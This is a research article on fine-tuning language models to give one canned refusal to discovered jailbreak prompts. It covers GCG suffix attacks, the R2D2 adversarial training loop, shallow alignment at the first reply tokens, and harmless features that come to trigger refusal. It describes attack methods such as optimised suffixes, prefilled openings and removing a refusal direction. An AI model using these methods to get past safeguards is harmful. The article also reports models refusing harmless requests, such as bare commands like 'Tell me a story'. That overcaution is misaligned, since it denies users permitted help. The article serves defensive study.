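# What language models learn when trained to give one canned refusal to discovered attack prompts

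## How a canned-refusal fix is made

A language model with safety training will usually decline a request for something like bomb-making instructions, but users and researchers keep finding wordings that get the answer anyway. One common fix is to collect the prompts that worked, pair each one with the same *canned refusal* ("Sorry, I can't do that"), and train the model further on the pairs. These are called *discovered prompts* because a person or a program had to search for them. The fix is a form of *safety fine-tuning*, further training on examples meant to make a model decline harmful requests.

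Each training example pairs an attack prompt with the canned refusal, without an explanation of what was wrong with the request, so many different rules fit the same examples. The model could learn to refuse requests about bomb-making, prompts that end in a string of gibberish, or requests phrased as commands. Which rule it learns depends on how the developer sets up the training.

### Tokens, fine-tuning and attacks

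A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the reply up to that point (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*). For example, if a six-token refusal starts with "Sorry", which has a probability of 0.5, and each of the next five tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole refusal has a probability of about 0.3.

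Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the wanted text more probable. The usual measure of error, or *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the wanted reply. It is zero when the model is certain to produce that reply and grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. *Fine-tuning* is more training of this kind, on a smaller and more selective set of examples, after the model has learned language in general from a vast body of text. Each example pairs a prompt with the reply the developer wants.

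*Red teaming* is the practice of attacking a model to find its failures before malicious users do. People first did this by hand, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) complained in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, that companies still relied on manual red teaming, which scaled poorly. Automated red teaming uses a program to search for attacks. The best-known such program is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds arbitrary tokens to the end of a harmful request, then changes them to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is a guide". In each round, it uses the model's gradients (numbers showing how a small change to the input would change the output) to shortlist token swaps that should make this opening more probable, then tries them and keeps the best.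 It often repeats this for hundreds of rounds. The finished suffix usually looks like nonsense to people.

Researchers score such attacks by the *attack success rate*, the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues,

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

where x_1 to x_N are the attack prompts, f_T(x_i) is the model's reply to one of them up to a length of T tokens, y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply shows that behaviour and 0 if it does not. The details matter more than they seem to. Earlier papers had cut replies off at different lengths, and that choice alone could shift the measured rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixed T at 512.

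### Find, pair, train, search again

The loop begins with a search for prompts that work. A developer can use GCG or train a second language model as the attacker. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains an attacker that earns a higher reward when a classifier judges the target's reply toxic and when the prompt reads like natural text. Attackers of this kind tend to produce similar prompts. One in the paper, trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, succeeded 98% of the time against Gemma-2b-it, a small open model, by writing almost the same prompt over and over. A developer who fine-tuned on those prompts would in effect be training on one example.

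A third way is to take existing attack prompts and keep those that work on the model in question. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 adversarial prompts from a public collection and drew 64 replies to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They found that 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful reply and 5 always did. The other 2,388 produced harmful replies only some of the time, so a developer who tests each prompt once will miss many of them.

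Developers next pair each attack prompt with a refusal. With a canned refusal, this step takes one line of code because every prompt gets the same text. The alternative is a separate refusal for each prompt. Lee and colleagues gave the target model each of 1,024 attack prompts with an added instruction to refuse, then fine-tuned the model on its own refusals.

Training on the pairs raises the probability of the refusal after each discovered prompt. Developers usually mix in *utility data*, ordinary requests with helpful answers, so that the model stays helpful. *AutoRed* (2025), for example, added 7,000 general instructions to 2,000 discovered prompts to keep the model from becoming "overly aligned".

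Then the search starts again, because success on the old prompts is little evidence of success on untried ones. How often the search restarts varies between methods. MART, a method from 2023, alternates between an attacking model that writes new prompts and a target model that trains on safe answers to them. *Active Attacks* (2025) periodically fine-tunes the target on everything collected so far, then brings in a fresh attacker to look for what the last one missed. *ReSI* (2026) chooses the attack sources, training method and data mixture anew in each round. In *GPT-Red* (2026), attacker and defender train against each other by reinforcement learning. The defender isn't trained on a fixed string and can score well either by refusing or by giving a safe version of the answer.

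### R2D2 and the attempt before it

The earliest serious test of this fix against optimised attacks failed. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) judged that running GCG during training would take too much computation, since a single attack string could take hours to craft. Instead, they used harmful prompts written by human red-teamers and trained the model to answer with text beginning "I am sorry, as an AI model". Training on harmful prompts alone quickly made the model give this refusal to every request, including harmless ones, so they mixed harmful prompts into ordinary instruction data at a rate of 20%.

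Adding harmful prompts to the training mix hardly changed the model, LLaMA-1-7B. GCG attacks succeeded 96% of the time with or without those prompts, and 95% of the time when training continued from a model that had already finished its instruction training. Jain and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the model had never trained on a GCG suffix. The results for harmful requests with no attack attached are harder to explain. Their success rate fell only from 95% to 94% with the harmful prompts in the mix, and to 89% when training continued from the finished model. Because the model had barely learned to refuse even these plain requests, the result gives little evidence about whether a canned refusal can protect a model from attacks it has trained on.

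Mazeika and colleagues tested that question with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. The method dates from early 2024 and used Mistral 7B as its base model. Methods that need less compute have followed, but R2D2 remains the clearest worked example of the loop because its search for attack prompts and its training run at the same time.

The obstacle was again cost. GCG needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to produce one attack on a model of this size. R2D2 avoids starting afresh by keeping a persistent pool of 180 test cases. Each case holds an attack prompt x and a target, the opening of the harmful reply that the attack tries to bring about. Training then runs for 500 iterations, as follows:

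1. Draw 8 test cases at random from the pool.
2. Improve each attack prompt with 5 steps of GCG against the model as it currently stands, and store the improved version.
3. Compute the losses on the improved prompts and on a batch of ordinary conversations.
4. Update the model's weights.
5. After every 50 iterations, reset a random 20% of the pool, so that the attacks do not all settle into the same pattern.

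The pool saves computing time. The R2D2 run uses 4,000 attack prompts in all (500 times 8). At 20 minutes each, building them from scratch would take more than 1,300 hours on one processor. The whole run, including training, took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. The drawback is that each attack is still unfinished when it is used. On average, a place in the pool receives about 110 GCG steps over the entire run, while the model keeps changing.

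The loss has three parts, which R2D2 simply adds together. Writing f for the probability that the model assigns to a text, the *toward loss* is

−log f(refusal | x)

and it falls as the fixed refusal becomes more probable after the attack prompt. The *away loss* is

−log(1 − f(target | x))

and it falls as the harmful opening becomes less probable. The third part is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on utility data, here a set of conversations called UltraChat.

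The toward loss is about 4.6 when the refusal has a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9. The away loss is about 2.3 when the harmful opening has a probability of 0.9 but only 0.01 when that probability is 0.01, so it strongly affects training only while the attack is likely to succeed. It also doesn't specify what the model should write in place of the harmful text, so the canned wording comes only from the toward loss.

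The toward loss and the away loss also overlap. The refusal and the harmful opening are competing replies to the same prompt, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Once the refusal has a probability of 0.9, the harmful opening can have at most 0.1, and the away loss can be no larger than about 0.1. In theory, then, the away loss adds little once the toward loss has made the refusal likely.

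The exact form of the loss term that pushes a model away from harmful responses has caused trouble in practice. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tried R2D2's version in their own training method and could not find a model that was both robust and still of some use. They minimised log f(target | x) instead. This quantity has no lower limit, so training would keep pushing the probability of harmful text down even when it was already tiny. They added a cut-off to prevent this. Jain and colleagues had also tried to push the model away from harmful responses, by raising the ordinary loss on them. Their model ended up answering almost any prompt by repeating words such as "cannot" or "harm", or, with less of this training, a single token.

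R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack used in its training. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size that had been through several rounds of manual red teaming by its developer. (The full results table in the same paper gives 5.5% and 32.5%.) GCG never succeeded against R2D2 with short, self-contained harmful requests, but it succeeded 21% of the time when the request came with a passage of context. The gain was also smaller against attacks that differ from GCG.

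Zephyr 7B is a more informative comparison for R2D2 than Llama 2, which began from different weights and had different training throughout. Zephyr shares R2D2's base model and much of its training code, its makers did not train it to avoid harmful output, and GCG succeeded against it 69.5% of the time. The two models still differ in more than one way, because Zephyr also had a round of training on preferences between answers.

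On MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues described this as gaining robustness "while preserving general performance". That description is generous given the half-point gap, though some of the gap may come from differences in the two models' instruction data. Xhonneux and colleagues later found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests.

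Their own method keeps the same canned refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that", but searches for attacks by slightly changing the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which is much faster than swapping the tokens themselves. They calculate that the full R2D2 training takes 299 times as much computation. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) applies the same technique to prompts from a generative model, and still takes its harmful behaviours from HarmBench and its utility data from UltraChat.

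### Why developers choose a fixed reply

The obvious reason to use one fixed refusal is that nobody has to write or check a separate one for each prompt. In a method like R2D2, the work saved is small compared with the computation needed for the search, but a generic refusal also remains a correct answer to every attack prompt, even though the prompts change each time the program draws them.

Using the same refusal for every harmful prompt is especially useful to experimenters, because a difference between two trained models then cannot come from the wording of their target refusals. Two papers use several canned refusals instead of one. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses eight static refusals and assigns one to each prompt by a fixed rule, which makes the training set reproducible from run to run. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), which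 trains on jailbreak prompts, picks each reply at random from 20 templates such as "I can't comply with that." The stated purpose is to avoid overfitting to any single refusal pattern.

A fixed reply is also easy to check, because a program can look for the words. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) flags a reply as a refusal if it contains any of 22 phrases, among them "sorry", "i cannot" and "illegal", and calls this "a cheap signal". The check can mislead, since a helpful answer about what is illegal would count as a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues found that an older check of this type agreed with human judges on about 70% of replies, against 93% for their own classifier. On replies that opened with a refusal but then gave the harmful content, the older check was right only 45% of the time. A developer who trains for a phrase and then tests for the same phrase may therefore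 overestimate how well the fix works.

The last reason to use a stock sentence is that it gives attackers no hints, whereas a refusal written for a particular request may repeat part of the request or reveal which detail triggered the refusal. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the fixed reply "I apologize, but I cannot and will not provide assistance with this request", followed by a line saying that the request appears harmful. They cite efficiency, consistency and "preventing information leakage" as their reasons.

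Unlike R2D2, SafeThinker sends its canned refusal from outside the model. A small classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates whether the request is harmful. If the classifier is confident that it is, the system sends the fixed text and the model writes nothing. Sending this text changes no weights, so the advantages of *sending* a canned refusal do not show that a model should *learn* to produce one.

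### The four ingredients

At least four parts of this process change the model: the discovered prompts, the fixed wording of the refusal, the away loss and the utility data. Studies tend to vary several of these at once.

| Study | Attack prompts | Refusal text | Away loss | Utility data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Written by human red-teamers, never updated | One fixed text | Tried, but the model broke down | Four-fifths of the mix |
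| Mazeika and colleagues (R2D2) | GCG suffixes, updated during training | One fixed text | Yes | UltraChat |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Small changes to the model's representation of the prompt | One fixed text | Yes, in another form and with a cut-off | UltraChat |
| Gupta and colleagues | Existing prompts that sometimes worked on the model | The model's own safe replies | No | None, or one harmless prompt per attack prompt |

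Three differences might explain why R2D2 succeeded a year after the 2023 attempt failed: R2D2 had a working away loss, trained on the kind of attack it would later face, and started from a better base model. Fu and colleagues trained five models on GCG prompts with refusals as targets and with utility data, but without an away loss. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens was enough to cut the success rate of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every setting they tried. An away loss is therefore not necessary for a sizeable gain against this family of attacks, and the choice of training prompts looks like the more important difference. How much an away loss would have added is unknown, because they did not run that comparison.

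The same caution applies to blaming the canned refusal for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues used no canned text and no away loss, but their models still began to refuse most harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

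## Why the training mostly changes the first words of the reply

The refusal "Sorry, I can't do that" is only a few tokens long, and the training loss counts every one of them. Even so, safety training tends to change a model much more at the first few tokens of its reply than at later ones. Researchers call this pattern *shallow alignment*. It limits what a model can learn from a canned refusal, because the model can start its replies differently while the rest of its behaviour changes little.

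### Measuring the change token by token

To find where training has changed a model, researchers compare it with its *base model*, the version that has learned to predict text but has had no training in how to answer users. Both models read the same prompt x and the same beginning of a reply, and each gives a probability for every possible next token. The *KL divergence* measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are:

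D_k = Σ_v p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

Here v runs over the vocabulary and y_<k is the part of the reply before token k. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If training raises one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.99 and shrinks all the others in proportion, the divergence is about 4.5. If training raises that probability from 0.95 to 0.99 instead, the divergence is only about 0.02.

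Alignment is shallow when D_k is large for the first few tokens and small after that. The term comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which does not set a numerical threshold. The researchers paired each of 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They computed the divergence at each token of those answers for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and found that it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

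The text was a harmful answer, so the result describes a model that has already begun to comply. The safety-trained model and the base model give very different probabilities for the first words of the answer, but similar probabilities for later words once the answer is under way.

### How much the opening words decide

Safety-trained models of that generation began their refusals with very few different phrases. On the same 330 requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

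Qi and colleagues then tested how much of the safety came from these openings alone by giving the base models the first words of a refusal and letting them write the rest. GPT-4 judged whether the finished replies were harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
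| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, the base models were about as safe as the safety-trained versions, which gave harmful replies 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the time with no opening supplied. Shorter openings were less reliable. After "I cannot", the base Llama-2 model still produced a harmful reply about one time in six. In ordinary text, a sentence starting "I apologize, but I cannot" doesn't usually go on to grant the request, and the base models had already learned this pattern. A developer could therefore get most of the visible safety by changing only the first few tokens of the reply. The experiment shows that this easy route exists, though it doesn't prove that real safety training works this way.

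Newer models show the same pattern. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B begins most of its refusals, and almost none of its compliant answers, with the token "I". Qwen3-8B does the same with either "I" or "As".

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can begin a refusal differently. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two of them, made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Most of their replies to harmful requests opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. The first token still had a large effect, even when it was not itself a refusal. Forcing the reply to start with one safety-related token, such as "Safety", reduced harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based one. Longer safety-related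 openings were mostly no better.

### Why the later tokens teach so little

Suppose a developer trains a base model to answer an attack prompt with "Sorry, I can't do that", which we can treat as six tokens. The base probabilities below are invented. Each is the probability of one token of the refusal, given the prompt and the refusal tokens before it.

| Token | Base probability | Loss | Share of total loss | Push on the token's score |
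|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.01 | 4.61 | 84% | 0.99 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.69 | 13% | 0.50 |
| I | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2% | 0.10 |
| can't | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1% | 0.05 |
| do | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 1% | 0.02 |
| that | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 1% | 0.01 |

The first token accounts for 84% of the total loss of about 5.49. The base model would hardly ever start with "Sorry", but once it has, it can nearly finish the sentence by itself.

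A token's loss does not exactly measure how hard training pushes the model to change its prediction of that token. A model computes a score, or *logit*, for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss pushes the wanted token's score up by 1 minus its probability, which is shown in the last column of the table. The first token receives 59% of the total push and the first two receive 89%, so the push is spread more evenly than the loss but still falls mostly on the opening.

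Training can also succeed by changing the probabilities of only the first two tokens. The whole refusal starts with a probability of about 0.4%. If training raises the probability of each of the first two tokens to 95% and leaves the other four unchanged, the refusal's probability rises to about 75%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their main assumption is that the base model becomes nearly certain of each next token once a reply is far enough along. For every harmful prompt x and paired reply y in the training data, and for every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

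p_base(y_{t+1} | x, y_1 … y_t) > 1 − ε  for all t > t_c

The argument then has two steps. A change to the weights changes the logits, and a change to the logits changes the probabilities. When one token already has almost all the probability, the second effect is weak, because even a noticeable change in the logits barely moves the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues show that its size is below (2ε)^(1/2). They assume that the first effect, the sensitivity of the logits to the weights, is never larger than some constant C. Multiplying the two gives a bound on how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to the weights (θ) when training starts:

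‖∇_θ p(· | x, y_1 … y_t)‖ < C(2ε)^(1/2)  for all t > t_c

If the base model gives each later token a probability of at least 0.99, then ε is 0.01 and the bound is about 0.14C. Later tokens would then contribute little to the gradient in ordinary fine-tuning and in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

The measurements are much less extreme. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, and measured the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions, as the theory predicts, but levelled off at around 0.5. When ε is 0.5, the bound equals C. The response is below C for any token, however hard it is to predict, so the bound does not show that later tokens matter less.

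Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their data as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many different wordings could come next. That is reasonable, and the sharp rise suggests that the model learns less from later tokens, but we can't determine how much less by applying the theorem to these numbers.

A second part of the theorem extends the argument from the first training step to many. It requires limits on the size of the gradients and on how quickly they change, and the maximum learning rate it allows is lower for longer runs. In effect, it covers only training that moves the weights a limited total distance. It is hard to say whether a real run of several hundred steps stays within that limit.

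The assumption covers harmful answers as well as refusals, so the theorem is also relevant to the divergence that Qi and colleagues measured. If the base model is already confident about how a harmful answer continues, training it to refuse will hardly change its predictions far into that answer.

The away loss in R2D2 does little to change this, because it also acts only on the opening of a reply and doesn't train the model on what to do in the middle of a harmful answer.

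### When the refusal never varies

These experiments used varied refusals rather than a canned one. The Llama-2 refusal that Qi and colleagues quote as an example is 325 tokens long, and long refusals can discuss the particular request. Training on a fixed string should concentrate the change even more in the first words. Whatever the prompt, "I" always follows "Sorry," in the training data, so the model can memorise the rest of the sentence within a few updates. Lyu and colleagues' assumption should therefore be almost exactly true for the canned refusal, though it holds only loosely for varied ones.

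The model can't memorise when to begin the canned refusal, because it also trains on utility data, where replies open in other ways. It has to use the prompt to determine whether "Sorry" comes first. In practice, the first token becomes a yes-or-no label for the prompt, and the remaining tokens add almost nothing to what the model learns about harmful requests. This follows from the arithmetic above, but testing it directly would require comparing canned and varied refusals on the same prompts, token by token.

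*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) includes an experiment close to the limiting case, in which the refusal is a single token. The study compared language models trained on differently filtered text, after fine-tuning each one to refuse a set of health questions and answer general instructions normally. Replacing the written refusals with one special refusal token gave broadly similar results. The study was about filtering, not attacks, but it suggests that a model can learn much the same refusal behaviour without learning to write a refusal sentence.

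A fixed opening also affects what happens inside the model. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, worked out the gradient that the first refusal token sends to the model's last layer. For training example i it is

g_i = W p_i − w_r

where w_r is the vector that stands for the wanted token r, and W p_i is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If every refusal starts with the same token, w_r is the same in every example, and all the examples push the model's internal state in a similar direction. If refusals start in different ways, the pushes spread out.

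Labunets measures the spread with *stable rank*, which roughly counts the directions a set of vectors covers. For the first-token targets, it equals 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first token. A single canned refusal gives a value of 1, the lowest possible. Four equally common first tokens give 4. Twenty different templates that all begin with "I" still give 1, so varying the wording only after the first word does not raise the stable rank.

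People with access to a model's internals can sometimes switch off refusal by removing a single direction from its internal state. In experiments on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, more varied openings went with higher stable rank and made refusal harder to remove this way. Larger models may behave differently, and Labunets presents the result as a case study.

Some researchers use "shallow" in a related sense, for a refusal that depends on a few components of the network. This concentration also varies with the training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, once with plain replies and once with replies that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, training on plain replies produced a refusal signal that peaked in the middle-to-late layers and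 then declined, while training with reasoning produced one that grew gradually through the network.

Repeating the fixed words may matter more than what they mean. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every safety reply was enough to raise over-refusal.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Qi and colleagues gave a simpler explanation based on the training data. People who write example refusals put the refusal first. They don't naturally write replies that start to comply and then stop, so the model is never trained to stop partway. (Qi and colleagues later trained models on such replies.) Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a similar gap because it scores the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that could be penalised.

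*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the RLHF argument. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the training signal at position t depends on the covariance between h_t and the gradient of the log-probability of the token chosen there. If the first k tokens already determine whether the reply will be harmful, later tokens don't change h_t, so the covariance at their positions is zero and they get no training signal.

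Young's paper has no experiments, and its theorem does not apply directly to canned-refusal fine-tuning, which has a separate target for every token. Young does warn that a model could diverge from its base model late in a reply without being any better at stopping a harmful answer. All positions in a reply share the same weights, so training aimed at the first words can also change later predictions by accident.

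That warning matters because the late divergence isn't always close to zero. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, it fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. They also looked for tokens that the base model rated more likely than the aligned model did. Most were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, with little harmful content. The number of these tokens fell along the reply from about 45 to 35 for harmful prompts, but it also fell from about 30 to 25 for harmless ones, so some of the pattern probably reflects a general change to a chat style, unrelated to safety. The counts also need caution because they come from comparing the Llama-3.1 base model with the chat version of the earlier Llama 3.

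Bach and colleagues attribute this to how gradients flow through the model. In their account, early tokens receive stronger gradients because they depend on less preceding text and influence the prediction of everything that follows. Later tokens depend on a long context, which dilutes their gradients.

The part about distance is not very convincing for current language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which every token passes through the same number of layers and the attention mechanism links distant tokens directly. The influence of early tokens on later ones is a more plausible cause, but it doesn't explain why the change should fade within a few words.

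The two accounts also make different predictions. If predictability is what matters, a hard-to-predict token late in the reply should still receive a strong training signal. If position is what matters, it should not. Three recent experiments bear on this:

- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. The largest divergence from the base model appears near the decision and not at the first words.
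- In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, the divergence on safety prompts stays high throughout the reasoning and the final answer. On general prompts it stays low.
- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes after training. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average drop in log-probability was 3.3 for its baseline and 9.0 after training in stages.

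All three experiments suggest that the depth of the change depends on what the training asks for, which fits the predictability account better. They don't settle the matter, because each changed the training method as well as the position of the informative tokens. The third experiment's baseline is also a reason not to exaggerate how shallow the change is. Without special effort to deepen the training, the log-probability of a typical unsafe token well into the reply fell by 3.3, which makes it about 27 times less likely, assuming natural logarithms.

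The training data may also contribute to this effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (a different research group) found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal separating better replies from worse ones often lies in the early tokens. This is true of a canned refusal by design, since the first word already shows that the model is refusing.

### Models can recognise harm without refusing

A model's internal states may still indicate that an answer is harmful even when the model fails to stop it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested this by examining models' internal states when a reply already contained a long harmful passage. By that point, the models had almost stopped refusing. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four test sets.

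Chat software places a short marker, the *assistant header*, before each of the model's turns. The researchers then inserted this header into the middle of the reply. They trained a simple linear classifier, or *probe*, to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the model's internal state at the header. The probe was right more than 99.5% of the time across several families of models. The same kind of probe did substantially worse when it read the state at the last word of the reply, and inserting an ordinary line break instead of the header also worked less well.

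Inserting the header also often made the models refuse again. When Zhang and colleagues let the models continue from it, most of the well-aligned ones refused over 95% of the time. This is probably because refusal training always takes place just after the header, so the models have learned to act on signs of harm there and not elsewhere. A DeepSeek reasoning model refused less reliably after the header, although the probe still identified harmful replies nearly every time.

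A successful probe shows that the model's internal state contains information about harm, but not that the model uses it when choosing the next word. These models had also been through full commercial safety training, so the result doesn't show how much training on canned refusals alone would improve a model's recognition of harm. Still, it does mean that a shallow refusal is poor evidence that the model understands harm only superficially.

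Other work supports this. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a harm detector that uses the internal layers of language models and can check a reply while the model is still writing it. It outperformed leading open-source safety classifiers with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. In the reasoning models that Yang and colleagues studied, the internal refusal signal partly matched that of ordinary chat models while the model read a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the first token of the reply.

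*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that deleting the weights most involved in writing harmful answers greatly reduced those answers, while the models could still largely refuse harmful requests, detect them and explain what was wrong with them. The paper suggests that refusal acts as a gate in front of a separate ability to produce harmful text. A gate at the start of the reply would not be enough on its own, because Lyu and colleagues found that failures can also arise later, even in a reply that opened with a refusal.

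## Which features of a prompt come to trigger refusal

The developer hopes the model will learn to refuse requests because they are harmful. But attack prompts usually share harmless features too. For example, they may all be short commands or mention computers. A *refusal trigger* is a harmless feature that the model has learned to associate with refusing. In "Tell me how to build a bomb", the model should refuse because of the bomb, but the harmless phrase "Tell me" becomes a refusal trigger if the model starts to refuse other requests that begin the same way.

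Refusal triggers are features of the prompt, while shallow alignment concerns how far into the reply the training has an effect. A model could have either problem without the other. It could correctly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but still comply with a harmful one once an attacker gets it past the first few words of its reply. Or it could be able to stop partway through a harmful answer and still refuse a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe.

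Which features come to trigger refusal depends as much on the utility data as on the attack prompts. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one training example in eight is an attack prompt and that every attack prompt is a command, while only 5% of the utility requests are commands. Commands that should be refused then make up 12.5% of the training data, and commands that should be answered make up about 4.4%, so refusal is the right response to 74% of commands. If half of the utility requests were commands, that figure would be 22%. In both cases, the topic of a request is a better guide than its grammar to whether the model should refuse. Still, training strengthens any feature that lowers the loss, and grammar is easy for a model to detect.

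### Commands and polite requests

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed while chatting with the R2D2 model that phrasing a request as a command could trigger refusal. The model refused "Tell me a story" but went along with "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a command to give bomb-making instructions but answered the polite version. They attribute this to collections of harmful prompts such as HarmBench, which tend to use commands like "Tell me" or "Give instructions".

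They then wrote a test set, Harmless, of 40 harmless requests in the same grammar, and counted the refusals by hand. Most of the requests are like "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", though one is about how to "kill a linux process". R2D2 answered 17 of the 40 (42.5%). Zephyr 7B, the most closely related model without adversarial training, answered all 40.

The 42.5% doesn't show by itself that grammar is to blame, because the study didn't include polite versions of the same 40 requests. A model that refused most things would get the same score. But R2D2 scored 5.74 out of 10 on MT-Bench, the test of general conversation. If it had refused 57.5% of those questions too, and each refusal had scored 1, even perfect answers to the rest would have brought it only to about 4.8. So R2D2 refuses selectively. Many MT-Bench questions are also commands, though usually longer and more detailed, so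 the trigger may be closer to "short, bare command" than to commands in general.

Politeness had a less dramatic effect across HarmBench's harmful requests than in the bomb example. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded these requests politely, R2D2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of them. *MixAT* (2025), which proposes its own training method and retests earlier ones, reports 7.5% for the same model on 40 HarmBench requests in their original wording. If both tests used 40 requests, that is five harmful answers against three. The rewording may also have softened the requests, since Zephyr 7B gave harmful answers to 52.5% of the polite ones and 85% of the originals. Xhonneux and colleagues also found several harmful answers that the classifier had marked as safe, so it may have undercounted. Politeness clearly changed R2D2's response in some conversations, but these figures don't establish how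 often.

Like R2D2, the small open model OLMo-2-7B-Instruct responds to the form of a request. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that sentence structure can affect whether the model refuses a harmful request.

### Why the usual tests missed the problem

A chat model normally receives each message inside a *chat template*, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking and where the model's reply should begin. Xhonneux and colleagues pointed out that researchers were testing safety with the template but most kinds of usefulness without it. For example, researchers conventionally run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions, without a template. In real use, the template is present for every request.

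This mismatch can hide over-refusal almost completely. Without the template, a model behaves more like a plain text predictor and may hardly refuse at all, so a model that refuses most requests in practice could still score well. ARC is even less informative because it compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so the model never writes a reply in which it could refuse.

Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr 7B's 60.3%. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave both models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, R2D2 refused 308 of them (5.4%) and Zephyr refused none. *MixAT* later found that the template lowered R2D2's MMLU score from 56.1% to 47.8%, but Zephyr's only from 56.2% to 55.6%. Refusing 5.4% of the questions could lower R2D2's score by at most 5.4 points, not 8.3, so the template seems to have made its answers worse in other ways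 too.

Using the same template for every test solves this problem. Xhonneux and colleagues advised others to take care over this, but in their own main comparison they ran MMLU and ARC without the template and put the refusal counts in an appendix.

### The same refusal with different triggers

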